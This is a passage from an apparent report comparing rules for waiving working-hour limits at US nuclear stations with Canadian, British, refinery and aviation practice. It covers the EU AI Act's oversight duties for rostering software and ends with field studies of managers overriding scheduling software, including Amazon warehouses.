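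Before a station can waive the limits on working hours, the operations shift manager or a senior site manager must decide that safety makes the waiver necessary. For guards, the security shift manager can make the equivalent decision about site security. Saving money or restarting the reactor sooner is not a sufficient reason. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, stations must also limit waivers, as far as practicable, to circumstances they could not reasonably have controlled.

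The shift manager therefore rings the station's other specialist. If he can arrive by 23:00, Eva can go home and nobody needs a waiver. NRC staff reasoned similarly about a case in which a guard post closed while one guard was working a second shift under a waiver and another had come in on his day off without needing one. They said the guard under the waiver should be the one to leave.

If the other specialist can't be reached, a supervisor must assess Eva face to face, no earlier than 19:00, four hours before the extra work begins. He must be trained in fatigue and qualified to direct her work, although a supervisor qualified only to oversee it may do the assessment if nobody qualified to direct it is on site. He considers the hours she has worked over at least the past 14 days, the time of day when she'll be working, and whether a lapse could affect equipment that matters to safety. He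 also decides whether to set conditions on her work.

The research Desaulniers presented at the briefing gives good grounds for the first two checks. In one experiment, people who spent six hours a night in bed for 14 days developed mental impairments like those of people who had been awake for 24 to 48 hours. In a survey of more than 100 shift supervisors at US nuclear stations, over 90% said their operators were less alert at certain times of day or on certain days of the schedule.

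NRC staff say the supervisor's assessment should establish that the worker won't become fatigued during the extra work. This requires a prediction, because someone who seems alert at 22:00 may be too tired to work safely three hours later. Eva's supervisor might learn that she slept badly on Sunday but well on Monday. He might then agree to the extra work on condition that a second technician checks each step and that she stops at 01:00, whether or not she has finished.

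The station must record why the waiver was necessary, what work it covers, how long it lasts, and the grounds for both decisions. The shift manager signs the waiver at 22:30, and Eva starts working under it at 23:00. If she finished at 22:55, she would not have exceeded the limits and the station would have no waiver to report.

The waiver also disrupts Wednesday's roster. Eva finishes at 01:00 and needs ten hours off, so she can't start before 11:00, four hours later than usual. Tuesday's 18 hours still count towards the limit for any 48-hour period, so without another waiver she would have to leave by 19:00. Somebody else has to cover the morning, and software that lists who can lawfully do so would be useful.

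In the staff's example of a longer repair, a crew of four works in pairs on successive 12-hour shifts. The shift manager needs to establish the safety reason only once, but a supervisor must assess each worker again before each work period. The station can record everything on one form, but it must report a separate waiver for each limit that each person exceeds in each period. If all four workers exceeded two limits in each of three periods, the repair would add 24 waivers to the national total.

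Some stations stop work instead of seeking a waiver. At a station that two NRC commissioners visited in January 2011, a team repairing an emergency diesel generator ran out of hours when it had nearly finished, and the station halted the job for 24 hours. Kriss Kennedy, an NRC regional official, said at the briefing that the station could have used a waiver if it met the criteria, but he called the threshold "pretty high". Managers looking back at a maintenance job often conclude that they could have prevented the overrun. Waiting gave the team time to rest but left the station without the generator for another day, and nobody at the briefing established which choice was safer.

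### What workers admit and supervisors notice

If Eva tells the supervisor at 22:00 that she is too tired to work safely, she cannot work under the waiver. A self-declaration like this leads to a fatigue assessment, which differs from the assessment for a waiver. A station also carries out a fatigue assessment when somebody notices signs of impairment, after certain events, and as a follow-up to an earlier one. These assessments mostly address how tired a person is now or was when something went wrong. NRC staff say the people who carry them out need no training beyond the general fatigue training.

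Self-declaration catches some tired workers but works least well for those who have been short of sleep for a long time. David Dinges, a sleep researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told the NRC briefing that the more sleep people lose over many days, the more likely they are to report that they are "good to go". Supervisors also have trouble spotting fatigue early. According to Desaulniers, visible signs, such as a slack face, typically appear only after a person's thinking has deteriorated.

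Commissioner William Ostendorff, who had commanded a submarine, thought this account left out the crew. People on watch together notice when a colleague is tiring and can send him for a walk or a coffee. Dinges agreed that this was important but knew of only a few studies on whether teams notice an impaired member and how they compensate. Control room crews are also better placed to do this than some other workers under the rule, who spend much of their time alone.

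Fred Brown, an NRC inspection official, offered indirect evidence when he reported that two-thirds of the fitness-for-duty cases stations had notified to the NRC came from random tests and one-third from tests prompted by someone's behaviour. Colleagues and supervisors had evidently missed most of the people caught by testing. These were drug and alcohol cases, and a person can fail a random test without showing impairment at work, so the comparison probably makes supervisors look less observant than they are. However, there is no random test for fatigue, so nobody can count the fatigue cases that supervisors miss.

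An accurate software record adds to the supervisor's assessment for a waiver because it can show a build-up of long shifts over the past 14 days that the worker no longer feels and the supervisor can't see.

### Emergencies, storms and exemptions

The limits on working hours do not apply during an emergency that a station has declared under its emergency plan, so it needs no waivers then. They still apply while a hurricane is approaching and no emergency has been declared. Winds above 40 miles an hour make travel unsafe, so a station keeps its essential staff on site, but it typically does not declare an emergency until winds reach 74 miles an hour. In 2009 the NRC said it might choose not to enforce the limits in this interval if the station requested an exemption and had a procedure that gave off-duty staff time and a place to rest.

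The COVID-19 pandemic created a much longer interval. In 2020 the NRC offered to exempt individual stations from the limits if they managed fatigue in other ways. The news article *New Rules for Nuclear Plant Workers* reported that six stations could already schedule 12-hour days for two weeks, and that employees could work up to 86 hours. Critics feared that the industry was bending the rules too far.

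The NRC also grants exemptions to individual stations based on their circumstances. For 60 days from 6 January 2026, it eased some working-hour limits at Palisades, a Michigan plant that had closed in 2022 and that its owner was preparing to restart. According to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plant Gets All-Nighter OK*, maintenance staff and the covered chemistry and radiation-protection staff could work under the looser outage limits instead of the normal ones. A maintenance worker on 12-hour shifts could have one day off a week instead of two. Under such an exemption, supervisors do not have to assess each worker before the longer week begins, and the waiver count does not include the extra hours.

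### Why waivers fell

*Managing Nuclear Worker Fatigue* (Lochbaum, 2017) summarises the fullest national figures, which come from an analysis by the NRC's research office. David Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists and represented it at the 2011 briefing. In 2000, some stations were issuing more than 7,500 waivers a year, and about a third issued over 1,000. In 2010, the first full year of the new rules, all the operating reactors together used 3,800. By 2015 the total was 338, three or four per reactor. The NRC (2026) says numbers have continued to trend downwards but gives no later totals.

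#### Narrower grounds

Before 2009, stations followed the NRC's 1982 guidelines, *Nuclear Power Plant Staff Working Hours*, which allowed up to 16 hours of work in 24 hours, 24 in 48 hours and 72 in seven days, with eight hours off between work periods. An NRC notice shows that the standard wording stations adopted required the plant superintendent, his deputy or a higher manager to approve any deviation in advance. That wording did not limit deviations to safety or security reasons.

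The NRC's *10 CFR 26, Final Rule, Reg Analysis, Appendix 3* estimates how much difference the stricter test would make. Analysts reviewed waivers that six stations had issued to 1,865 people in 2003 and 2004, and judged what would happen to each under the new rule.

| Outcome under the new rule | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No waiver needed any more | 506 | 27% |
| Waiver no longer allowed, outage work | 1,285 | 69% |
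| Waiver no longer allowed, reactor running | 54 | 3% |
| Waiver still needed and allowed | 20 | 1% |

Stations had mostly used waivers to get through outages. Of the 1,865 people, 82% had a waiver of the 72-hour weekly limit, and the work of 300 of them could have affected how long the outage lasted. Very few of the waivers dealt with the kind of safety problem Eva's supervisor faced.

This is strong evidence that the change in the law could by itself have eliminated nearly all waivers. If a third of about 65 sites each issued more than 1,000 waivers in 2000, the national total was above 20,000, and 1% of that is around 200. The 2015 total is close to that, but this may be a coincidence. The analysts counted people, and where they could, they counted consecutive waivers for the same person only once a week, whereas stations now count every limit waived in every work period. The new rule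 also added limits, such as minimum days off, which created new reasons for waivers.

The number of waivers fell by 91% between 2010 and 2015. The same test applied in both years, so narrower grounds for waivers can't directly explain the fall.

#### Fewer people and looser limits

The 506 people who would no longer need a waiver included engineers, whom the new limits did not cover, and workers who had exceeded 24 hours in 48 but not the new limit of 26. The changes in the rule's coverage and limits account for at most about a quarter of the waivers in the sample. They happened in 2009, so they don't explain the later fall. A few reactors closed between 2010 and 2015, but far too few to explain much of it.

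The NRC loosened one requirement in 2011. Stations that chose the 54-hour average no longer had to meet the days-off minimum, so they no longer needed waivers from it. The timing is consistent with this change reducing the number of waivers, but the national totals do not show how many of the 3,800 waivers in 2010 concerned days off.

#### Better planning

Lochbaum's explanation is that station owners learned to manage shifts within the rules, and the inspectors' reports support him. Kennedy told the NRC briefing that by early 2011 most sites were using few waivers or none, and that the exceptions were mainly understaffed work groups. Stations could fix such shortages by hiring. Anthony Pietrangelo, the Nuclear Energy Institute's chief nuclear officer, said that stations had hired more people because of the rule, and that they had fewer unplanned shutdowns than in the 1990s, when outages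 lasted 75 days.

Planning can also mean postponing work. One station suspended loading a spent-fuel canister over a weekend, delaying it by two days, because it could not tell how long the job would take. Another postponed a transformer test because the only qualified person on site was close to a limit. Inspectors found no case in which complying with the rule had directly harmed safety. However, postponing a job lowers the waiver count just as finding a rested replacement does.

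#### Software that blocks breaches

Software probably helped too. A program that warns a supervisor on Thursday that somebody will run out of hours on Saturday gives him two days to find a replacement. But witnesses at the briefing said tracking software was already in everyday use by February 2011, near the start of the later decline in waivers, so software could explain a change after that only if it improved or people used it better. Software can also raise the count by revealing a coming breach that a supervisor with a paper roster would have missed.

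To isolate the effect of rostering software, researchers would need to know when each station installed it and what it did, and then compare stations that installed it at different times. The national totals lack this information. The NRC's *Annual Fatigue Results Form* breaks waivers down by type of duty, outage status and number per person, but does not identify the software.

The totals are now also small enough for one event to distort them. Grand Gulf, in Mississippi, reported 69 waivers in 2015, more than any other station. Of these, 54 were connected with a mock attack that tests the guards, and they made up 16% of the national total. Stations may exclude such exercises when they calculate guards' days off or average hours, but not when they apply the limits of 16, 26 and 72 hours.

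A low waiver count is also a poor measure of how often supervisors use their judgement. A supervisor who rearranges the crew every day and sends tired operators home will report no waivers, just like one who approves whatever the software proposes. Stations record formal fatigue assessments, which capture some stand-downs, but a supervisor can informally let an operator finish early without leaving any record. The fall in waivers therefore can't show whether supervisors have come to defer to software.

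### The changes of 2026

In March 2026 the NRC issued Part 53, a set of licensing rules for new kinds of reactor. Supervisors at stations with a Part 53 licence may assess a worker for a waiver remotely if a trained person is in the room with the worker. The NRC's June proposal would allow the same at existing stations.

The NRC reasons that video technology has improved greatly since 2008 and that remote assessment could speed up decisions. Everyone in a station's fitness-for-duty programme takes the necessary training, so the person in the room could be a junior colleague of the worker. That colleague might hesitate to contradict a supervisor who badly wants the repair finished. But a supervisor who knows the worker well may judge better by video than a stranger in the room.

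The proposed exception for sequestration would cover storms and pandemics that force staff to stay on site. It would last up to 60 days, with fatigue controls similar to those the NRC allowed during the pandemic, and a station would have to apply for an exemption to extend it. The NRC presents this as less burdensome than individual waivers or exemption requests. However, a supervisor would no longer have to assess each person before they worked the extra hours. Workers could still declare themselves unfit, and stations would still have to assess anyone who seemed impaired.

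Finally, stations would stop sending the NRC annual reports on waivers and fatigue. The NRC argues that the reports have shown few waivers and a falling trend, which it takes as a sign that the limits work, and that ending the reports would save work for both the NRC and the stations. An NRC reporting form lists the burden as 82 hours per response, about two working weeks. Stations would keep their records for inspectors to examine. They would also still have to review each year anyone who had received more than one waiver, and use the waivers to judge whether they had enough staff.

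Losing the station reports would affect outsiders more than the NRC. The NRC's *2015 Annual Fatigue Reports* (2016) put reports from individual stations on public record, so anyone could add them up or see which station relied on waivers most. Without them, a renewed rise in waivers might be visible only to inspectors who looked for it. The 60-day exception would also make the trend harder to read, because hours that now require a waiver during a long storm would no longer need one.

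Public comments closed on 27 July 2026. It is unclear whether the NRC has since issued a final rule, or what objections anyone filed to the fatigue provisions. In 2011, Lochbaum objected that the industry's request for relief from the days-off rule without a formal change in the law would shut the public out of the decision, but the 2026 proposal has at least gone through public comment.

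## Rules and guidance in other countries and industries

US nuclear law specifies which managers may approve a waiver of the work-hour limits and requires a supervisor to see the worker first. Regulators elsewhere leave more of these decisions to the employer, and some let the employer set the limits as well.

### Canadian nuclear stations

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) sets its limits on working hours in *REGDOC-2.2.4, Fitness for Duty* (2017). The limits apply to a station once its licence includes them. They cover certified staff, security officers and others whose impaired work could cause a significant incident, a group that normally includes everyone in the minimum crew.

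People in these posts may work 16 hours in 24, as in the United States, and 28 in 48, two more than US law allows. The station chooses between a limit of 60 hours in a fixed seven-day period and one of 120 hours in any 14 days. The 60-hour limit is lower than the US limit of 72 hours in seven days, but an operator can still work 72 hours in six days if they fall across two of the fixed periods. For example, if a station counts from Monday to Sunday, he can work 12-hour shifts from Wednesday to the following Monday, with 60 hours in the first week and 12 in the second. He must then stop, because the CNSC allows no more than six such shifts on consecutive days. The long-run limit is an average of 54 hours a week, which a station may calculate over 13 weeks, about the same as the calendar quarter that the US industry asked for and did not get.

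After three or more 12-hour nights in a row, an operator must have 72 hours off. To maintain the minimum crew, the station may cut this to 48 hours once every three months for each person. A shift manager who is one operator short could therefore bring someone back a day early without a waiver, as long as that person had not already had a shortened break in those three months.

Otherwise, a station may exceed the limits only in exceptional circumstances, to prevent an unreasonable risk to safety or security. It must have a process for authorising and recording each case, and must take extra measures against fatigue. The CNSC does not specify which manager has to sign, or require anyone to assess the worker face to face. Eva, the technician who needed until 01:00 to repair a diesel generator, would spend 18 hours on site. A Canadian station's procedure might let a manager approve that by phone.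 But because she would be there for more than 16 hours, the station would also have to arrange a proper place to sleep, compulsory rest periods and recovery time afterwards.

The station must keep records of the shifts people work and of every breach, including those in exceptional circumstances. REGDOC-2.2.4 does not itself require the station to report breaches to the regulator, so it does not produce a national count like the American one. If a worker's mistake may have contributed to a safety-significant incident, the station must also record that person's shifts for at least the week before. It must periodically use such records to judge whether the limits work. Unlike a count of waivers, these records can reveal a problem with hours that were within the limits.

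### British plants and railways

Britain's main limit on weekly hours is the 48-hour average set by the Working Time Regulations 1998, but most employees may opt out in writing without giving a reason, and the employer must keep a record of who has done so. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the rail regulator, warns in *Managing rail staff fatigue* that complying with these regulations is not enough, because some lawful shift patterns can still be fatiguing. Employers also have a general duty to assess and control the risk from fatigue. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces that duty at refineries and most other plants, and its *Human factors* lists guidance on shift work, including the ORR's.

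The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) relies heavily on its inspectors' judgement. ONR's *Staffing Levels and Task Organisation* guides them when they assess a nuclear operator's safety case. A shift manager would have to check the station's own procedures to find out who may approve extra hours.

The ORR's guidance, updated in August 2024, gives more detail about approving breaches of limits, which each rail company sets for itself. *Do*, the chapter on putting a fatigue plan into practice, advises companies to allow breaches only with prior approval and in exceptional circumstances, such as extreme weather or equipment failure. The approver should be trained in the process and should first ask whether somebody less tired could do the work at another time. The approver should then consider the worker's recent shifts, alertness and travelling time, the time of day and the demands of the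 job, and write down the risks and what the company will do about them.

Significant disruption to services can justify a breach under the ORR's guidance, whereas a US nuclear station may not use a waiver just to restart its reactor sooner. But the ORR does not count long-standing vacancies, training or planned shutdowns as exceptional, because managers can foresee them. That test would have ruled out many of the waivers that US stations issued in 2003 and 2004 to get through outages.

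Companies can also treat limits as targets. After the 1988 Clapham Junction rail collision, which killed 35 people, many British rail companies adopted limits based on what seemed operationally achievable at the time. According to the ORR, companies then routinely planned up to those limits even when less tiring patterns were available. Optimising software could make this worse because a solver incurs no penalty for approaching a hard limit. If the limit is 60 hours, the solver won't favour a 50-hour week over a 60-hour one unless a soft preference rewards shorter weeks.

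### Refineries and petrochemical plants

The American Petroleum Institute (API) developed RP 755, a voluntary standard for US refineries and petrochemical plants, after the Texas City explosion. The current version is the second edition, *Fatigue Risk Management Systems for Personnel in the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2019).

According to *Fatigue Risk Management System* (Lerman, 2010), the first edition required the worker's immediate supervisor and another manager to take part in exceptions and to document a risk assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. Plants could extend shifts only to fill unplanned gaps or to carry out safety-critical tasks. The limits allowed an operator on 12-hour shifts to work seven in a row, or 14 during an outage, and allowed a single shift to last up to 18 hours. Fourteen 12-hour shifts come to 168 hours, while Canada's rolling limit for nuclear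 operators is 120.

Staff at the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, criticised that edition in *Draft Recommendations Evaluation for Public Comment* (2013). They noted that API's own technical report linked working more than 60 hours a week with reduced safety. API answered that a plant with a full fatigue programme could afford some flexibility on hours. The CSB staff replied that nobody had shown that such a programme would compensate for this flexibility, and that most of its components were optional. They also objected that supervisors had to "take appropriate steps" about tired workers without being told which steps. The standard let supervisors stand workers down but did not specify who would fill the empty shift, or whether a worker who admitted to fatigue could face discipline.

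The second edition met some of these objections. According to CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2021), it turned several recommendations into requirements and made approval stricter for the exceptions with the greatest fatigue risk. It is less clear whether it tightened the limits on hours. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that this was the intention, while the CSB described the limits as simpler and more flexible. According to Inspectioneering's *API Releases New Edition of RP 755 to Address Worker Fatigue* (2019), the new edition also covers callouts and gives guidance on validated tools for assessing a person's fatigue. Such tools might help a supervisor who cannot tell by looking whether someone is fatigued, although the ORR considers the evidence for adopting alertness monitors on railways still immature.

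Britain's regulator, HSE (2024), describes the RP 755 limits as triggers for further risk assessment, not as working-time limits, and says that consistently working to them would be unacceptable in the UK. CSB staff quoted the same wording in 2013, so HSE originally wrote it about the first edition of RP 755.

At least one rostering program also lets schedulers break the RP 755 rules. Shiftboard's *API RP 755 Fatigue Management in Oil & Gas* (2020), a vendor's account of its own product, explains that the program shows schedulers which rule they are breaking and why, and logs the exception. A sample report shows a worker with 25 shifts in a row, where the maximum is seven. A manager can see from the log that somebody overrode the rule and what justification they entered, but an entry alone does not prove that anyone assessed the worker.

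RP 755 is meant for people who commute daily, so remote oilfields need other rules. At its Alaskan operations, ConocoPhillips requires a supervisor to complete a fatigue checklist and a superintendent to give approval before anyone works more than a week beyond a normal stint. Working more than 42 consecutive days requires the same two steps, and the work must also be critical and the extension as short as possible. The worker must then spend at least 72 hours away.

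### Why a good fatigue score does not prove a roster safe

Many British employers used HSE's Fatigue and Risk Index, a fatigue model, to check rosters. ORR's *Benefits and limitations of fatigue risk assessment tools* explains that a fatigue index of 10 means that, on average, one in ten people working the pattern will feel very tired at some point during the shift. If a crew of twelve works a shift with that score, and their chances are independent, there is about a 72% chance that at least one of them will feel very tired, so a manager can't conclude from a score of 10 that the crew is rested.

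Investigators have made a similar mistake. Basacik (2018), in *Fatigue*, quotes a British rail incident report that used the index to conclude that a driver "should not have been suffering from any fatigue issues", but the index gives an average for the shift and cannot show whether a particular driver was fatigued.

Thresholds encourage this misuse. A 2008 report suggested indicative thresholds for the index, but according to the ORR they reflected what most of the rail companies surveyed could achieve at the time. Staff on a roster below the threshold could still be badly fatigued. HSE withdrew the index from its website in June 2021. Its notice, on the page for HSE's *The development of a fatigue / risk index for shiftworkers*, lists among its reasons that the Excel software was ageing and that some users had misused the index to justify work patterns that clearly needed further action.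 People who still have a copy may use it if they understand its limitations.

The ORR advises against treating any threshold as a hard boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Rostering software does this if it uses a fatigue score as a hard limit rather than a soft preference. The ORR recommends designing the roster according to good practice, checking it with a model, and then asking staff how tiring they find it.

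The ORR accepts that the models are useful for comparing rosters and can help a manager choose someone for overtime whose recent shifts make fatigue less likely. It also warns that relying on a score alone can restrict work unnecessarily, so a supervisor may sometimes have good reason to override a bad score as well as a good one. In New South Wales, ITSR's *Use of bio-mathematical models in managing risks of human fatigue* (2010) applied the same caution to legal limits on train drivers' hours, which took no account of the time of day and did not restrict night work.

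### Commander's discretion in aviation

European aviation rules let the captain, or commander, change working hours, a power that resembles a waiver and a stand-down combined. If something unforeseen happens after the crew has reported for duty, the captain may extend the day's maximum flight duty period by up to two hours, or three if the flight carries extra pilots. The captain may also shorten the rest period that follows, but not to less than ten hours. If the circumstances could lead to severe fatigue, the captain must instead shorten the duty, lengthen the rest, or do both.

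Before extending a duty or reducing rest, the captain must ask all the crew members how alert they are. The captain reports any such change to the airline. If the change exceeds one hour, the airline must add its comments to the report and send a copy to the aviation authority within 28 days. The airline must also have a non-punitive process for the use of this discretion, so that captains can refuse to extend a duty without fear of punishment.

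Suppose fog delays a crew's last flight, which would then end 90 minutes after the normal limit. The captain can accept the extension if the crew is fit, and the airline and the authority will receive a report. If the same rotation needs an extension every other week, the delay is no longer really unforeseen, and the airline should change the roster. Under European guidance, airlines should review rotations where captains have used their discretion, and avoid relying on this discretion at home bases, where standby crews should be available.

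The captain is partly judging his own fatigue, whereas the supervisor in a nuclear waiver assesses someone else, although he may be tired too. David Dinges's warning that people short of sleep often report feeling fit applies to a captain at the end of a long day. Consulting the crew provides a check, but a junior pilot may hesitate to tell the captain that he looks exhausted. The US airline rule requires both the captain and the airline to agree to an extension, which brings in someone who may be better rested but has a commercial reason to want the flight to go ahead.

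### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act regulates software, not working hours. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" uses, which could include a rostering system that allocates tasks according to people's behaviour or their personal traits or characteristics. A program that gave fewer night shifts to operators it predicted would be slow at 04:00 would fit that description. One that only checks who is on leave and who holds a fire-brigade qualification probably would not, though a lawyer could argue that a qualification is a personal characteristic.

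A rostering system could also qualify as a safety component in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, which includes the supply of electricity, gas and water. This would be hard to argue for a program that only allocates weekend shifts, but easier if a station relies on the program to guarantee its minimum crew, because the Act's definition of a safety component includes one whose failure endangers people. However, the preamble describes these components as protecting infrastructure or people directly, and a roster does so only indirectly. A supplier might also avoid the high-risk category by showing that the program only does preparatory work for a human decision and poses no significant risk, but that exemption is not available if the program profiles people.

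Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that the person overseeing it can understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable that person to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. A separate article requires the employer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not require anyone to measure whether supervisors who know about over-reliance check the roster more carefully.

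These duties apply only to software that counts as AI, which under the Act must infer from its inputs how to generate outputs. The preamble excludes systems that merely execute rules defined by people, and the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude some established methods of mathematical optimisation. There is therefore a good case that a purely rule-based optimiser like the one in Suita, with limits and weights written by people, falls outside the Act. But the preamble also includes logic-based systems that draw inferences from knowledge encoded by people, and a solver produces rosters that nobody wrote down. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so the matter is unsettled. Adding a component that learned from past absences to predict who would call in sick would make the system much easier to classify as AI, though a supervisor could rely too heavily on the system with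 or without it.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on these high-risk uses. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so the date that applies depends on the amending legislation. Under the original text, systems on the market before the start date generally came under these duties only if their design later changed significantly, so an old rostering program could remain exempt for years.

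### The override powers compared

The AI Act row describes the power to reject a system's output, and that power does not let anyone exceed a limit on hours. The RP 755 row describes the 2010 procedure, which the 2019 edition tightened for the riskiest exceptions.

| Rule or guidance | Who decides | Grounds | Assessment | Record | Outside reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear waiver | Operations shift manager or senior site manager; security shift manager for guards | Safety or site security | Supervisor sees the worker face to face | Reasons, work covered, duration and basis for approval | Annual report to the NRC, which has proposed ending it |
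| Canadian nuclear limits | Station, through its own process | Exceptional circumstances, to prevent unreasonable risk | Station's own fatigue measures | Shifts and all breaches | None required by REGDOC-2.2.4 |
| British 48-hour week | Worker, by opting out | None needed | Employer's general duty to assess risk | List of workers who opted out | No routine report |
| British rail guidance | Trained staff whom the company authorises | Safety or serious disruption, with no practicable alternative | Risk assessment before approval | Risks, decision and countermeasures | None specified for individual approvals |
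| RP 755 | Immediate supervisor and another manager | For extended shifts, unplanned gaps or safety-critical tasks | Joint risk assessment | Assessment and mitigation plan | Voluntary standard; plants track exceptions internally |
| European commander's discretion | Captain | Unforeseen circumstances after reporting for duty | Captain consults the crew, and judges his own fatigue | Report to the airline | Copy to the authority if the change exceeds one hour |
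| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Overseer whom the employer appoints | No particular grounds required | Overseer interprets the output and watches for over-reliance | System logs, for at least six months | Serious incidents |

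## Field studies of people who override scheduling software

Managers who have the power to change a roster do not necessarily change it well. Most field research on how they use that power comes from shops, hospitals and warehouses, where mistakes are frequent and usually have minor consequences. These studies help explain why people override software, but they mostly measure the results in money or time.

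### Editing rosters in shops

Scheduling software for shops forecasts how many customers will come, using past demand and the weather, and assigns staff to match. *Optimizing work schedules*, a 2015 UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School summary of an article by three business researchers, reports that Starbucks planned in 15-minute steps. At that scale, even the best software tends to be wrong at least half the time. Some baristas had to close a shop at night and open it again within five hours. A hard limit, such as the ten-hour break in US nuclear rules, would have excluded those rosters automatically, but without one, baristas depended on a manager to notice the problem.

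The department-store chain Belk had people correct its automated schedules. They did so about half the time, and gross profit rose 2% within a few months. The business school's account includes no comparison with stores that kept to the software's schedules, so prices, products or the season could account for part of the rise. Retailers also usually leave store wages out of gross profit, so a manager could raise it by adding staff even if the extra wages exceeded what the extra sales brought in.

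Kwon's *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (2024) includes a chapter, written with Ananth Raman and Jorge Tamayo, on how managers can raise labour productivity by overriding an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff. In another chapter, Kwon argues that inconsistent schedules may match staff to demand more closely but can make people late or absent more often. A manager who overrides the tool to make someone's hours more consistent may therefore gain more from reliable attendance than they lose by matching staff to demand less closely. But labour productivity is output per hour worked, so a manager can also raise it by rostering fewer people, which in a plant would mean a smaller crew.

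### Costs the software did not count

Some manual changes make sense only once you know what the software leaves out. UCLA Anderson Review's *A Scheduling Tool that Considers Employee Preferences* describes Sandeep Rath and Kumar Rajaram's study of anaesthetists at Ronald Reagan UCLA Medical Center. Each month the hospital puts some of them on reserve. A reserve doctor earns an extra $1,000 if called in, usually the day before, and nothing extra otherwise. Overtime costs $180 an hour. Ordinary staffing software counts the call-in and overtime payments, but not the salary of a doctor with nothing to do or the annoyance of one who keeps a day free and isn't called in.

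Rath and Rajaram estimated these hidden costs from the hospital's past decisions. For example, suppose a coordinator could put one more anaesthetist on reserve, with a 60% chance that the hospital will need her. Calling her in would cost $1,000 but save ten hours of overtime, worth $1,800, so the extra reserve would save 0.6 × $800 = $480 on average. If the coordinator weighs the costs sensibly and still declines, he must put the hidden cost of an unused reserve day at $480 ÷ 0.4 = $1,200 or more, since there is a 40% chance that she won't be needed.

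The study found that leaving a reserve doctor uncalled costs significantly more than calling one in, and that idle time costs substantially more than overtime. With hidden costs included, the model's staffing plan was 16.5% cheaper than the hospital's actual staffing, a difference of $2.17 million a year. Part of that saving is estimated inconvenience, which would not appear in the hospital's accounts. The method also assumes that the coordinators had good reasons for their decisions. If one of them regularly spared a friend from reserve duty, the model could count the favour as a real cost.

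Still, the study gives a good reason not to dismiss manual edits as interference. A plant's planner may avoid calling in the same operator twice in a month because he knows she'll stop answering the phone. Once somebody adds that risk to the model, he no longer needs to make the edit. Sun, Zhang, Hu and Van Mieghem (2022) pursued a related idea in a large warehouse field experiment on predicting when people will adjust an algorithm's instructions. A predictable adjustment may reflect a rule that is missing from the software.

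Sometimes the planner should change a scheduling rule rather than edit the roster by hand. In *Integrating Nurse Preferences Into AI-Based Scheduling Systems*, Renggli, Gerlach and colleagues built a trial model for a hospital training unit in which 33 nurses each had to work at least four days a week. The model assigned up to 20 people to some shifts, although no shift required more than eight. A planner could have moved the surplus nurses by hand every week, but each nurse would still have had to work at least four days. Reducing the minimum to two days produced a more efficient schedule.

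### When local knowledge helps

Saravanan Kesavan, one of the Belk researchers, and Tarun Kushwaha tested merchants' overrides of software's stock decisions in a field experiment at a retailer of spare car parts. The overrides significantly reduced profit overall, but the merchants did better than the software on products in their growth stage and worse on mature and declining ones.

A likely explanation is that a new part has a short sales record, so a merchant who knows which cars local garages are repairing can add useful information. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the record already reflects most of what the merchant knows, and his hunches mainly add errors. A merchant can also know only so much. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a car-parts retailer that supplies nearly half a million parts.

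This finding applies to rosters only with some adjustment, because a stock tool predicts demand from past sales, whereas a rule-based rostering program works from facts and rules people have entered. A supervisor can therefore improve a roster most when the records lack something important, such as an operator's recent illness or a valve that now needs turning by hand. In a routine week with complete records, the supervisor is more likely to upset a balance the solver has already found, for instance by using Thursday's only spare firefighter to improve Tuesday's cover.

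Overrides that always go in the same direction deserve suspicion. Researchers who studied store managers using an automatic ordering system found that the managers delayed orders it recommended, rushed to place others it had not recommended, and tended to increase the quantities. Local knowledge should sometimes call for a smaller order, so consistent increases look more like habit or self-protection. A manager whose boss blames him for empty shelves but not for a full storeroom has a reason to order too much. A shift supervisor who always adds one more person may be protecting himself too, although in a plant the extra person may well be worth the cost.

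### Amazon's warehouse managers

Amazon's experience shows how difficult it can be to separate knowledge from self-interest as reasons for overriding software. In July 2026, Business Insider reported on software that Amazon was testing to assign warehouse workers to stations. Some managers repeatedly bypassed the recommendations and asked engineers to switch the automation off, according to IT之家's account of that report, *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026).

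The managers had plausible reasons for overriding the software. According to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, they complained that it did not account for urgency or for differences between individual workers, and that it pulled people away from areas that needed them. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026) adds that they thought it overreacted to brief slowdowns.

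But some managers also wanted to keep more people in their own areas to protect output there. Amazon acknowledged in its documents that some sites had more staff than they needed and hid working hours by editing time records. Similarly, a shift supervisor who keeps a spare operator could be right that the night ahead will require one, or could be leaving the next crew short. Hiding hours would do more harm in a plant, because the software uses time records to determine who can legally come in to work.

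Amazon's planners concluded that good recommendations were not enough, and set a goal for 2026 of having the system enforce them. The company disputes the story's premise, saying that it is running small pilots at a few US sites, that managers still make the final decisions, and that some of the quotations came from an early planning document.

Amazon had tried something close to enforcement before. BloombergQuint reports that in spring 2019 executives told managers at one warehouse to rely on AutoFlow, a program that issued new staffing recommendations every 15 minutes. Managers could override it if they saw something go wrong, but their superiors mostly told them not to. The head of the shipping department, whose team could outperform the software at the time, recalled the early message as "let the train run into the wall" so that others could learn from it. A nuclear station could not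 test its software this way, because an error might leave the safe-shutdown post empty, whereas an error in a warehouse risks late parcels.

Even helpful overrides have drawbacks for workers. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) describes managers in warehouses that pack online orders as doing much to correct the algorithms' discrepancies. But it also finds that managers end up as the only source of unpredictability for workers. In a plant, unpredictability can cause fatigue. An operator who has slept all afternoon to prepare for a night shift may struggle to sleep that night if the supervisor moves him to the next morning.

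### Why overridden rosters can look worse

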